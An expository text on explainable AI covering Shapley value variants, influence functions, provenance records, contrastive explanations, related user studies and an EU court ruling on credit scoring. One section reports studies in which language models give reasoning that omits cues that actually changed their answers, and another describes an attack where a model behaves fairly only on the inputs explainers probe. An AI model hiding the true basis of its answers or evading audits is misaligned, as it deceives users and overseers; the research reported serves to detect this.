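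A group of three borrowers with incomes of 30, 34 and 44 thousand has a centroid of 36 thousand. To explain why a new applicant belongs to the group, a program needs only the groups' centroids, not the customer records. But the centroid is an average of those records, so adding a fourth borrower with an income of 60 thousand would move it to 42 thousand and change the explanation.

A nearest-neighbour model consists of its stored data, the number k and a way of measuring distance. Suppose the refused applicant, with an income of 36 thousand and 2 loans, has two possible neighbours. One earns 37 thousand and has 4 loans, and the other earns 40 thousand and has 2. If the program counts income in thousands, their distances are √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.2 and 4, so it shows the applicant the borrower with 4 loans. If it counts income in tens of thousands, the distances are about 2.0 and 0.4, so it shows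 the other one. The data are the same in both cases, and only the unit of income, a setting of the model, differs.

The labels are better understood as describing what a program reads when it produces an explanation. A useful trace must therefore also record where that material came from. The loan tree's threshold of 38 thousand, for example, is a parameter of the model, but a bank would have fitted it to past loans.

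*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that sometimes nobody can interpret a model's parameter without knowing about the data behind it. For example, a model might compute x₁ − x₂, where x₁ is the balance of an account that also holds a relative's money and x₂ is the relative's share. The model subtracts x₂ to recover the applicant's own money, and the relative's share may have no bearing on whether the applicant will repay. If x₁ were savings and x₂ an unrelated debt, the same weight of −1 would mean that x₂ counts against the applicant. Someone who has only the weights cannot tell these cases apart.

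### True to the model or true to the data

The longest-running argument about provenance concerns Shapley values, and a small example illustrates most of it. A model outputs x₁ and doesn't use x₂, but the two are equal throughout the data. They might be the income on an application form and the income on a tax return, each measured as the difference from the average, so both have a mean of 0. The case to explain is x₁ = x₂ = 1.

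The Shapley formula needs v(S), the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The interventional and conditional versions agree on three of the four values: v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = 1 and v({1, 2}) = 1. They disagree about v({2}). The interventional version fixes x₂ at 1 and draws x₁ from the whole population regardless, which gives an average output of 0. The conditional version infers from x₂ = 1 that x₁ must also be 1, so v({2}) = 1. The attributions are averages over the two orders in which the features can become known:

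φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

φ₂ = ½[v({2}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({1})]

The interventional values are therefore 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and the conditional values are ½ and ½.

Either answer can mislead users if the program does not show which version it used. An applicant who sees ½ and ½ may amend the tax return, which will not change the model's output. An auditor who sees 1 and 0 may conclude that the decision has nothing to do with x₂. If x₂ were instead a protected characteristic that x₁ mirrors, that conclusion would be wrong, because the model would separate people by x₂ as effectively as if it used x₂ directly.

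Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued for the interventional version on causal grounds in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019). A program's inputs cause its output, whatever causes what in the world, so the way to learn an input's effect is to set it and see what the program does. An input that the program ignores then gets a value of zero. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither version is right in general. They call interventional values "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data", and give a case where each does better.

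Their case for the interventional version is a lender. They trained a logistic regression on loans from the LendingClub platform to predict default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by one kind of Shapley value or the other, and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, by their averages. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result is close to being arithmetic. For a linear model with weights βᵢ and feature means μᵢ, the interventional value is

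φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

which is exactly how far the output drops when somebody sets feature i to its mean. The test ranks the features by the very quantity that it then measures. It also lets hypothetical applicants change one fact about themselves and keep every related fact fixed, which real applicants often cannot do. So the experiment illustrates what interventional values mean, but it is weak evidence that they would help anyone get a loan.

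The opposite case comes from biology, where researchers care about the disease rather than one particular model of it. Chen and colleagues took gene measurements from leukaemia patients, picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the true 40 than ranking them by interventional values, because conditional values also credited correlated genes that the Lasso had dropped. But interventional values did about as well once the researchers replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads weight over correlated features. The Elastic Net took seconds to fit, whereas the preparation for the conditional values had taken six hours. Credit for a correlated gene can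 thus come from the explainer or from how the model was trained, so a provenance record should include both.

In a third experiment, Chen and colleagues predicted death within five years for 25,535 participants in a US health survey, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size but not body mass index. The interventional value for body mass index was zero, but its conditional value was not, because body mass index correlates with features that the model does use. A nonzero conditional value can therefore show an auditor that a model depends on a sensitive fact through proxies, though Chen and colleagues concede that checking the correlations directly would also work.

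*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) criticises both versions, because conditional values require a second model of how the features are related, and interventional values require outputs for inputs that never occur. In the example above, v({2}) averages over pairs such as (−1, 1), although x₁ and x₂ are always equal. This is harmless when the model is x₁. But a neural network's output for an impossible applicant is unreliable, and a dishonest developer can exploit it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes an attack by Slack and colleagues in which a model discriminates on realistic cases but not on the unrealistic ones that LIME and one common way of estimating Shapley values send to it. An explanation that is "true to the model" may then describe behaviour that no real applicant ever encounters. *Epistemic values in feature importance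 methods* (2021) raises a different objection, that studying a model apart from the setting where people use it is a poor way to assess its effect on real populations.

Reporting both is a natural compromise, and *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes a way to split the value so that users can see the model and the dependencies separately. Subtraction illustrates the idea. For x₂, the conditional value of ½ is the sum of 0 from the model's use of x₂ and ½ from x₂'s tie to x₁. For x₁, it is the sum of 1 from the model's use of x₁ and −½ from x₁'s tie to x₂.

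The name of a setting is not enough to establish what a program computed. TreeSHAP, a fast method for models built from decision trees, has an interventional setting and a "path-dependent" one. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) explains that when a feature is missing, the path-dependent setting follows every branch and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way. This counts as a conditional method, but it captures only the dependencies that the trees contain. For a tree that tests only x₁, it would give x₂ zero, as the interventional setting does, instead of the ½ that the conditional definition requires. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) notes that the interventional mode of the popular shap package relies on a sample of background data and does not exactly implement the theoretical quantity. A record should therefore name the software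 and its settings as well as the mathematical definition.

For a refused applicant who asks about this lender's model, the interventional version is the better default because it gives no credit to features the model doesn't use. An auditor looking for proxies has reason to want the conditional version. An explainer should at least state which value function it used, since *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls a Shapley value without a stated value function "an underdetermined quantity". Stating it may not help people make better decisions, however. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews with one of eight Shapley variants or with no explanation. No variant made their decisions more accurate, but explanations made the participants more confident.

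### Tracing a prediction to training examples

The influential training cases, the other half of the explainability trace, are harder to identify. The direct method is to remove a case, train the model again and see whether the prediction changes. Doing this for every case in a large data set would take too much computation, so researchers estimate the result with *influence functions*, a tool from statistics that Koh and Liang brought to modern machine learning in 2017.

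Let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise the average loss L over n training cases. Now give one case z a little extra weight ε and let the parameters settle again. To a first approximation they move by ε × (−H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)), where ∇L is the gradient of the loss (the direction in which z pulls the parameters, with the sign reversed) and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which measures how strongly the rest of the data hold the parameters in place. The effect on the loss for a new case z′ is then

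I(z, z′) = −∇L(z′, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

per unit of extra weight. Removing z means setting ε to −1/n.

Suppose the model is a single number θ, the loss is ½(z − θ)², and the training data are the borrowers with incomes of 30, 34 and 44 thousand. Training gives θ̂ = 36, their average income. Here H is 1, and extra weight on the borrower who earns 44 moves θ̂ at a rate of 44 − 36 = 8. The formula predicts that removing this borrower will lower θ̂ by 8/3, or about 2.7. The actual drop is 4, because the other two incomes average 32. With only three cases, removing one is too large a change for a first-order estimate to be accurate. With 3,000 cases, the error would be about one part in 3,000.

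Deep networks break the assumptions in other ways. Training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum, and H is often close to zero in many directions, so inverting it means dividing by tiny numbers. If the curvature in some direction is 0.001 and a program estimates it as 0.01, the influence along that direction comes out ten times too small. H is also too big to compute in full for a large network, and implementations add a constant to stabilise it, which changes the answer. Basu, Pope and Feizi compared the estimates with actual retraining in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021) and found them fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones, with accuracy that varied between test cases. Even retraining is an uncertain standard, since two training runs on identical data can differ by more than the effect of one case.

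Some systems for language models look for matching text instead of estimating influence. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, takes a response from one of the institute's open models and finds long passages in it that occur word for word in the training data, usually within seconds. It needs the complete training text, which most companies do not publish. A match proves that the passage was in the training data, but not that it produced the response, because the model might have written the same words after learning from many paraphrases.

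In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang and colleagues scaled up a gradient-based relative of influence functions to a model with 8 billion parameters and a training text of over 160 billion tokens. Ordinary keyword search was still better at finding passages that contained a given fact, but the gradient method was better at finding passages that affected the model's prediction of it. A user who wants to check a fact needs passages that contain it, while a developer who wants to know why the model produces it needs passages that affected the prediction. If an interface labels either kind only as "source", the user can't tell which one they have received.

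### When a language model explains itself

People increasingly skip such tools and ask a language model why it gave an answer. The model generates its explanation like any other text, one token at a time, from its learned parameters and the text so far, including the question and the answer. Internal values from the earlier computation may still influence the explanation, but nothing in the procedure ensures that it reflects them. The path through the loan tree, by contrast, is the computation that led to the refusal.

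In 2023, Turpin and colleagues rearranged the sample questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. Models then became more likely to choose A on new questions, and they gave plausible reasons that didn't mention the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% in this line of work. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a reason to explain with evidence from outside the model.

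Models that write out long reasoning before they answer do better, but they still often omit what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain option. When a hint changed the answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may score differently. The test only detects the omission of a planted cause, and does not show that everything else in the reasoning is false. But the omissions are frequent enough that such reasoning should not be treated as a record of what the answer came from.

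### Two studies of explanations with evidence attached

Johnson and colleagues built a tool that separates the decision from its explanation. A conventional code analyser applies fixed rules to find security flaws, and a language model only explains what the analyser reported. Before writing, the model has to look up the rule that fired and read the flagged code, along with both ends of the path that unsafe data took through the program. The tool links the explanation to those places, keeps the analyser's own message visible and lists the files the model consulted. This is a good trace of the finding but a weaker one of the explanation, because a list of files shows what the model read and not whether its sentences follow from them.

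Twenty-four participants compared this version with an older one, in which the model saw only the analyser's message and a snippet of code. Each participant used both versions, in balanced order, on two sets of five findings, with fifteen minutes per set. Some findings were real flaws and others were false alarms.

| Measure | Older version | Version with evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts on findings | 46% | 53% | No detectable difference (p = .59) |
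| Proposed fixes rated correct | 19% | 41% | Odds of a better fix 2.6 times as high, 95% interval 0.93 to 7.09 (p = .069) |
| Usability score out of 100 | 77.3 | 85.0 | Significant (p = .011) |
| "Next steps are actionable", five-point scale | – | +0.67 | p = .057 after correction for multiple tests |
| Trust in the assessment, five-point scale | – | +0.04 | Practically unchanged |

The abstract reports the factor of 2.6 without its interval, which includes no effect. The verdicts are inconclusive because participants reached only 124 of 240 possible decisions. The new version also changed the layout and the organisation of the explanations, so the gains cannot be attributed to the evidence alone, and many participants credited the layout.

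The flat trust rating is the most interesting result, because developers of such tools usually defend evidence links as a way to build trust. In the interviews, participants valued the links for taking them quickly to the relevant code, where they could judge for themselves. Two said the annotations made the work easier but did not make the assessment more believable, although six said the links or annotations raised their confidence. Twenty of the 24 wanted the final judgement to stay with the developer. About half of the findings were false alarms, so a general rise in trust would have been a bad outcome. The links should help people trust correct findings more than false ones, and an average rating cannot show whether they did.

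*Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) comes closer to measuring this. It examined retrieval-augmented generation, where a system fetches documents and a language model writes an answer from them. Crowd workers saw two answers to the same question, one good and one deliberately limited, and chose the one they trusted more. They chose again after the system added an explanation to both. Depending on the question, the explanations listed supporting passages, linked each statement to a passage, or disclosed which aspects of the topic an answer had left out.

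Workers preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them. In 69 cases they switched from the worse answer to the better one: 27 times with statement-level links, 23 with lists of passages and 19 with notes on coverage. This is a large effect, but the explanations made the choice fairly easy because the worse answers carried plain warnings, for instance that they had "no traceable origin". The study therefore shows that people heed a truthful warning, at least when a better alternative appears beside it. It did not test wrong or irrelevant citations. The 300 comparisons also came from only 21 people, and the six who completed every task supplied 180 of them.

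Even with warnings, workers did not choose the better answer in 135 comparisons. Some preferred clearer or more practical text, and some considered sources irrelevant to matters of opinion. The warning was also inaccurate about provenance. An answer that a model writes without documents comes from its parameters and, through them, from its training data, so these answers had an origin, though nobody had traced it.

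### A record for the refused loan

A complete record for the loan tree is short enough to write out. The two explanations the applicant might receive need different records, even though both concern the same refusal.

| Field | "With one loan fewer, approval" | "Income counted −0.42" |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Income 36 thousand, 2 loans, savings 500, age 24 | The same |
| Output explained | The decision to refuse | The change from approval (1) to refusal (0) |
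| Model | The four-rule tree, with its version and date | The same |
| Use of the model | The program read the paths in the tree | The program ran the tree on 16 mixtures of two applicants |
| Other data read | None | One invented reference applicant: income 45 thousand, 1 loan, savings 3,000, age 40 |
| Meaning of "absent" | Not needed | The feature takes the reference applicant's value |
| Calculation | Exact comparison of paths, checked against the applicant's details | Exact average over all 24 orders, with no random sampling |
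| Indirect source | The past loans to which the bank fitted the tree | The same |
| Known limit | Holds for this applicant and this version of the tree | Another reference applicant can give different numbers; −0.42 is not the effect of a raise |

The World Wide Web Consortium has a standard vocabulary for such records, called PROV, and Chari and colleagues name its web version, PROV-O, as suitable for explanations. It distinguishes entities (things such as a file or a model), activities (events that use or produce them) and agents (whoever is responsible). In its terms, the core of the right-hand column reads:

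- *attribution* wasGeneratedBy *explanation run*
- *explanation run* used *tree*, *application*, *reference applicant*
- *tree* wasDerivedFrom *past loans*
- *explanation run* wasAssociatedWith *bank*

Following these links backwards resolves the puzzle of the centroids. The explanation run did not use the past loans, but the tree derives from them, so the attribution depends on them through the tree. PROV has no term for what "absent" means, or for the number of samples and the random seed that a LIME explanation would need. The bank has to add such fields itself, and the ten-item checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* covers most of them. "Derived from" also does not indicate how much any single past loan mattered. An estimate of that influence would be a separate entity, with its own method and error.

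Full disclosure can also reveal too much. If the bank had used a real customer as the reference applicant, the record would reveal that customer's finances. Sokol and Flach warn that exemplars can expose training data and that counterfactuals reveal exact thresholds. They suggest anonymised cases or vaguer wording such as "slightly more", but vaguer wording would leave the applicant without a number to aim for. A bank can avoid some of this conflict by giving an auditor the whole table and the applicant a sentence or two: "We compared your application with that of an invented applicant who would have been approved. The figure for income is its share of the difference between the two decisions, not the extra amount you need to earn."

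## Choosing the kind of explanation: associations, contrasts and causal mechanisms

The bank can tell the refused applicant either that having one loan fewer would have led to approval or that income contributed −0.42 to the decision. Both explanations are true of the same decision tree, but they answer different questions, and even a complete record of how the bank computed them does not show which one the applicant needs.

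In the Fact Sheets, Sokol and Flach sort explanations into three families, following a scheme that Johnson and Johnson proposed in 1993 for expert systems (programs that reason from rules supplied by specialists). An association links something about the case, the data or the model to the output. A contrast compares the case with another case or outcome and identifies the difference. A causal mechanism describes the process that produced the result.

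| Family | Explanation of the refusal | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | "Income and open loans counted −0.42 each, savings and age −0.08 each" | Which features account for the refusal, and in what proportion? | Which change would reverse it |
| Contrast | "With one loan instead of two, approval" | What separates this refusal from an approval? | How much the other features mattered, and why the bank counts loans at all |
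| Causal mechanism | "Your employer cut your hours, you took out a second loan to pay the rent, and the repayments used up your savings. You then failed the tree's tests on income, loans and savings" | By what steps did the refusal come about? | Which of these steps the applicant can change |

The last row combines two mechanisms. The bank can read the sequence of tests straight from the tree. The story about working hours and rent requires knowledge of the applicant's life and evidence that each event caused the next, and the tree contains neither. Sokol and Flach's own example of this family is a full causal model, which few lenders will have. They point out that most explanations are not causal and want explainers to make this clear to users.

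### Medium, scope and audience

An explainer could present the contrast about the second loan to the applicant as a spoken sentence, a two-column table or a drawing of the tree with two leaves highlighted, and it would belong to the same family of explanation each time. The Fact Sheets therefore list the medium separately, as a numerical summary, a plot, a text, a formal argument that the user can dispute, or a mixture. The medium still limits what an explainer can convey. A plot can show three dimensions, or four with animation, but the loan tree uses four features, and showing the decision as well would take a fifth dimension.

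The scope of an explanation is also a separate choice. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, call an explanation local if it concerns an individual decision and global if it concerns the whole model. Sokol and Flach add explanations of groups in between. Explanations at all three scopes can be contrasts. For the individual applicant, having one loan fewer would lead to approval. For a group, the same change would lead to approval for every refused applicant with exactly two loans. For the whole tree, approved applicants meet at least one of its three conditions for approval, and refused applicants meet none. Mistaking one scope for another leads to bad advice, because a refused applicant with three loans who pays off one still has two and would still be refused.

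The audience mostly affects an explanation's wording and detail. A loan officer and an applicant can use the same contrastive explanation, though the officer may also want the rule number.

Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, compared explanations given as a bar chart, a list of rules or a few sentences. Their 213 participants, 71 per format, adjusted the settings of a simulated egg cooker to get a soft-boiled egg, starting from an optimisation program's recommendations. Everyone cooked three eggs without an explanation and then three with one. The success rate rose from 29% of eggs without explanations to 54% with them. The formats did not differ detectably in success (p = .47) or in trust (p = .26).

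The sentences restated the rules, so comparing those two groups isolates the effect of format. The bar chart also changed the content, since it showed how much each setting mattered, while the rules and sentences gave ranges. With 71 people per format, a small difference could easily have gone unnoticed. The rise from 29% to 54% is harder to interpret, because the explanations always came after participants had practised on four eggs and contained strong hints. For an ostrich egg, the text recommended a yolk-to-white ratio between 0.6 and 0.7, an egg temperature between 32 and 34 degrees and a yolk temperature between 61 and 62, and the correct values were 0.7, 34 and 62. The study is evidence that the choice between rules and prose matters little, but it doesn't help in choosing between an association and a contrast.

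### Explanations that fit more than one family

An example can serve as an association or a contrast, depending on how the explainer presents it. The Fact Sheets put neighbouring cases and influential training cases under associations, but prototypes (typical members of a class) and criticisms (cases that the prototypes represent badly) under contrasts. All of these can be records of past customers. Suppose the bank once refused a 24-year-old with an income of 37 thousand, 2 loans and savings of 400. If the explainer presents this person as the most similar past customer, the applicant learns that people like them get refused, which is an association. If it presents the same person as a typical refusal, next to a typical approval with one loan, the applicant sees a contrast. A designer therefore can't choose the kind of explanation just by choosing a type of data. A prototype shown alone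 works as an association, even if it is labelled a contrast.

Other methods also fit more than one category. An influence estimate counts as an association, but it approximates how the model's prediction would differ without a certain training case, which is a contrast between two training sets. The Shapley values for the refusal are averages of contrasts, since each of the 24 orders gives a comparison of the tree's output before and after a replacement. They count as associations because the averaging hides the individual comparisons. Sokol and Flach count model internals among the associations, but the path through the tree is also the mechanism by which the program reached "refuse". It seems more useful to classify an explanation by the question the explainee can answer after reading it than by the method behind it.

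Contrasts and causes are closer than the three-way split suggests. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a long review of what philosophy and psychology have to offer designers of explainers, recommends a definition of cause by Halpern and Pearl. Informally, a set of facts is an actual cause of an event if

1. the facts and the event both occurred;
2. with some other values for those facts, the event would not have occurred;
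3. no fact in the set is superfluous.

By this definition, the refusal has three causes, which are the income of 36 thousand, the 2 loans, and the combination of savings of 500 with an age of 24. Neither the savings nor the age is a cause alone, because the tree would still refuse a 24-year-old with savings of 2,000 or a 30-year-old with savings of 500. These causes correspond exactly to the applicant's three counterfactuals, so the counterfactuals identify causes, but only causes of the program's output.

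### Changing the decision without changing the risk

The applicant could merge the two loans into one, and the tree's output would then change to approval even though the total debt is the same.

It is easy to see how a bank could end up with such a rule. Suppose that 5% of people with steady jobs default and 25% of people without, however many loans they have. Three quarters of borrowers with one loan have steady jobs, but only one quarter of borrowers with two. The default rates are then

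one loan: 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 25% = 10%

two loans: 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 25% = 20%

The number of loans is a useful test for a program that learns from these records, because the default rate is twice as high among people with two loans as among people with one. But if somebody with two loans pays one off, their job is no steadier and their risk of default stays the same. In causal statistics, P(default | loans = 1) is the default rate among people who happen to have one loan, here 10%, while P(default | do(loans = 1)) is the rate after somebody sets the number of loans to one, which is still 20% for the borrowers who now have two.

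A counterfactual from the tree describes the tree's output, not either of these probabilities. It states that the tree returns "approve" for an income of 36 thousand, 1 loan, savings of 500 and an age of 24. Sokol and Flach likewise separate actionable explanations from causal ones: following the suggestion will change the classification, but a causal reading of it can mislead. The distinction may not matter to an applicant who just wants the money, but a debt adviser who used the tree's counterfactuals as guidance on avoiding default would give bad advice.

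### The argument that contrasts suit people best

Designers who favour contrasts usually cite Miller. His argument has roughly five steps:

1. People mostly ask "why?" about events that they find abnormal or unexpected.
2. To be surprised by an event, a person must have expected something else. The question is therefore "Why P rather than Q?", even if nobody mentions Q. P is called the fact and Q the foil.
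3. Answering such a question takes only the differences between P and Q, and not every cause of P.
4. Complete explanations are too much for people to take in, and people are used to selecting one or two causes.
5. So an explainer should find out the foil and explain the difference.

The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, reject the second step as a general claim. They distinguish four questions, which look like this for a loan:

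- Why did the bank refuse me?
- Why did it refuse me rather than approve me?
- Why did it refuse me when it approved my sister?
- Why did it refuse me this year when it approved me last year?

They think the first question typically comes from curiosity, has no hidden foil, and calls for an unbroken chain of causes. If they are right, Miller's argument covers a surprised applicant but not an auditor who just wants to know how the tree works. Most counterfactual explainers are also limited to answering the second question in the list. Answering the third requires the sister's details (she might earn the same but have one loan). Answering the fourth may require an old version of the model, because the bank's rules may have changed while the applicant's finances have not.

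*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that another philosopher, Ruben, doubts that causal explanations are always contrastive and thinks traditional theories could handle the ones that are. This matters less to a designer, who can consider the philosophy of contrasts unnecessary and still find contrasts useful because they are short.

An explanation can be shorter when it only has to say why one outcome occurred rather than another, an idea Miller takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton. To explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", an explainer can mention just the six legs and leave out the eyes, wings and stingers. But it has to know the foil, which is the alternative the user has in mind. Lipton showed that reading "Why P?" as "Why P rather than not P?" doesn't help, because answering it still means listing all the causes. An explainer that guesses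 the foil may give a useless answer. Weld and Bansal imagine a user who asks why a program recognised an indigo bunting, a small blue bird. Mentioning the colour helps if the user expected a chickadee, but not if they expected a pair of denim trousers, which are also blue.

Weld and Bansal note that a classifier with two outputs has only one possible foil. For an applicant refused by the loan tree, that foil is approval, but the applicant may have expected a smaller loan, a higher interest rate or a talk with a human officer, none of which the tree can output. In Miller's invented dialogue, a user asks why the program did not classify an eight-legged creature as an octopus, and the program replies that it only classifies arthropods. Such a reply is the right way to handle a foil outside the model's range, because silently replacing the foil with "approve" would answer a question the applicant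 did not ask.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) measured how much shorter an explanation becomes when the foil, the alternative the user has in mind, is known. BDI agents are programs that choose actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. In the paper's running example, an agent fetches its own staff card on the way to getting coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including the absence of a colleague with a coffee machine and a preference for kitchen coffee over shop coffee. If the user asks why the agent fetched its own card *instead of a colleague's*, the answer has only two parts, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use that one. Winikoff repeated the comparison on 1,000 randomly generated plans. Once full explanations had more than ten parts, the median length of the contrastive explanations stopped increasing.

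Even if all five steps hold, they do not quite justify the counterfactuals that explainers produce, because a foil is an alternative *outcome*, whereas a counterfactual describes an alternative *input*. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) observes that this difference blurs with only two classes and is clear with several. It recommends a more demanding contrast, in which the foil represents the decision-maker's own reasoning, so that the explanation addresses the gap in that reasoning.

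With images, a counterfactual can be correct but useless as an explanation. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) argues that counterfactual methods applied to deep neural networks produce adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that flip the output. Weld and Bansal reprint a famous example, in which an imperceptible change to a photograph of a panda makes the network label it "gibbon". The change is a correct and very small counterfactual, but it doesn't answer "Why a panda rather than a gibbon?" because it involves no difference between the animals that a person would recognise. The loan tree avoids this problem because a change in income or loans means something to the applicant.

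Miller's evidence also comes largely from people explaining things to other people. It makes contrasts a sensible first choice for a refused applicant, but experiments on models are needed to find out whether contrasts help people understand or use a model.

### What the experiments found

Early experiments disagreed on whether counterfactuals improve people's performance. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) summarises several studies from 2022 and 2023 that found an improvement, and others from 2021 and 2022 that found no objective improvement. Ratings of usefulness and satisfaction were more consistently favourable.

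Röber and colleagues then ran a larger comparison. They recruited 236 people online to estimate Dutch house prices with help from a model, and assigned each person to one of four conditions: no explanation, feature importance (Shapley values), point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. A point counterfactual described one altered house that the model would value at 50,000 less, while an interval counterfactual gave a range for each feature. For a loan, a point counterfactual might read "with an income of 39 thousand, approval", and an interval counterfactual "with an income between 38 and 42 thousand, approval". Within each condition, some participants read sentences, some a table and some a graphic, so that the effect of the format could be separated from the effect of the kind of explanation.

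In the first of the experiment's three parts, participants saw 20 houses with the model's prediction and an explanation, and estimated the true price. Next, for 20 more houses, they estimated both the true price and the model's prediction before seeing that prediction. Finally, for 30 houses, they chose whether to make the estimate themselves or leave it to the model, with three of the ten features hidden half of the time.

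| Compared with no explanation | Reduction in price error, in standard deviations | p |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | 0.10 | .163 |
| Point counterfactuals | 0.12 | .079 |
| Interval counterfactuals | 0.16 | below .05 |

Only the interval group did significantly better than the group without explanations. The explanation types did not differ significantly from each other, although the abstract refers to the "superiority" of intervals, and the gap between 0.12 and 0.16 is small. The most useful comparison for choosing between families is feature importance, an association, with point counterfactuals, a contrast, and their results were nearly the same. None of the explanations helped people predict the model's output for a new house.

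In the final part, the interval group let the model make the estimate more often than the control group did when all the features were visible. The coefficient of 3.99 corresponds to odds about 54 times as high for a given participant, probably because many people made the same choice nearly every time. The effect disappeared when features were hidden. Participants tended to make larger errors when they made the estimate themselves, so relying more on the model generally helped here. But the model's accuracy was the same throughout, and Röber and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment cannot show whether intervals also make people follow a bad model.

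Winikoff compared contrastive explanations with full explanations and with no explanation. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three situations for each. Of 161 responses, 104 remained after checks. On a five-point scale, median trust with contrastive explanations was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone. With full explanations, the medians were 3.0 and 3.17 (p = .009 and .042), though the article is inconsistent about which of these two figures belongs to which system. This is the best evidence that contrastive explanations have an effect, but it doesn't show that they are better than no explanation. Median trust without any explanation was 3.33 and 3.5, and neither kind of explanation differed significantly from that. In two situations, people who read the full explanation were less convinced that the system had acted correctly than people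 who read nothing.

Winikoff also excluded 27 people whose short and long trust ratings disagreed, which is risky in a study of trust. The systems behaved sensibly in every situation, so the study could not test whether contrasts would help anyone notice a mistake.

Participants preferred the contrastive explanation in two situations and the full explanation in two others, with no clear preference in the remaining two. Winikoff suspects that a badly chosen foil was to blame in one case. The contrastive explanation covered why the robot had used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, but left out that the pancake was ready to flip, so it didn't help anyone wondering about the timing. Winikoff recommends letting users name the foil, which an interactive explainer is well suited to do.

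### Switching between families, and apparent conflicts

People ask different kinds of questions as a conversation goes on. In Miller's made-up dialogue, the user first asks why the program labelled a picture "spider" rather than "beetle", and gets a contrast, that the animal has eight legs rather than six. Two questions later, the user asks how the program knows that spiders have eight legs, and gets an association, that almost all the eight-legged animals in the training set were labelled "spider". A refused applicant might likewise first be told that one loan fewer would have been enough, then ask how much income had counted, and then ask why the bank cares about loans. The bank can answer that last question by citing the default rates of 10% and 20%, but it should not claim that loans cause default unless it has evidence beyond those rates.

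Users who switch between two families of explanation can get answers that seem to contradict each other. For example, the Shapley value for open loans was zero when the reference applicant differed from the refused one only in income. The refused applicant reads that loans had no effect, asks for a counterfactual, and learns that paying off a loan would bring approval. Both answers are correct. The reference applicant also has two loans, so loans cannot explain the difference between these two people, while the counterfactual compares the refused applicant with somebody who has one loan. The values of −0.08 for savings and age, computed against the reference applicant with one loan, are misleading in another way, because they look negligible even though changing both features at once reverses the refusal.

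An explainer can sort real conflicts from apparent ones with a few checks:

1. Confirm that both explanations concern the same applicant, the same version of the model and the same output. A risk score and a yes-or-no decision can depend on different features.
2. Run the model on the altered applicant. If the decision stays the same, the counterfactual is false and the explainer should withdraw it.
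3. Look up what "unimportant" means in the attribution. It may mean a small average effect, no difference from the reference applicant, or that the model never uses the feature. Only the last of these contradicts a counterfactual that changes this feature alone.
4. See whether the counterfactual changes several features that have an effect only in combination.

If both explanations pass, the explainer should show them together and explain why they differ: "The applicant we compared you with has as many loans as you, so your loans do not explain why the tree approved that applicant and not you. But the tree would have approved you if you had one fewer loan."

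The reverse also happens. In the earlier example of two matching income figures, the conditional Shapley value gave half of the credit to the one that the model ignores, and no change to that figure alone could alter the output. Somebody who wants to know what to *do* should therefore rely on a counterfactual that the explainer has checked by running the model, subject to any limits they set on what can change, and treat the attribution as background. (Two attribution methods can also disagree with each other, which calls for other tests.)

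### What EU law requires

In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on what such explanations must contain. An automated credit assessment had rated a woman as unable to afford a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, had reported a score that implied very good credit and had told her little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should receive, among other things, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which that value stays the same.

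The Court held that she has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this. However, the Austrian court "could" find it sufficient to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result.

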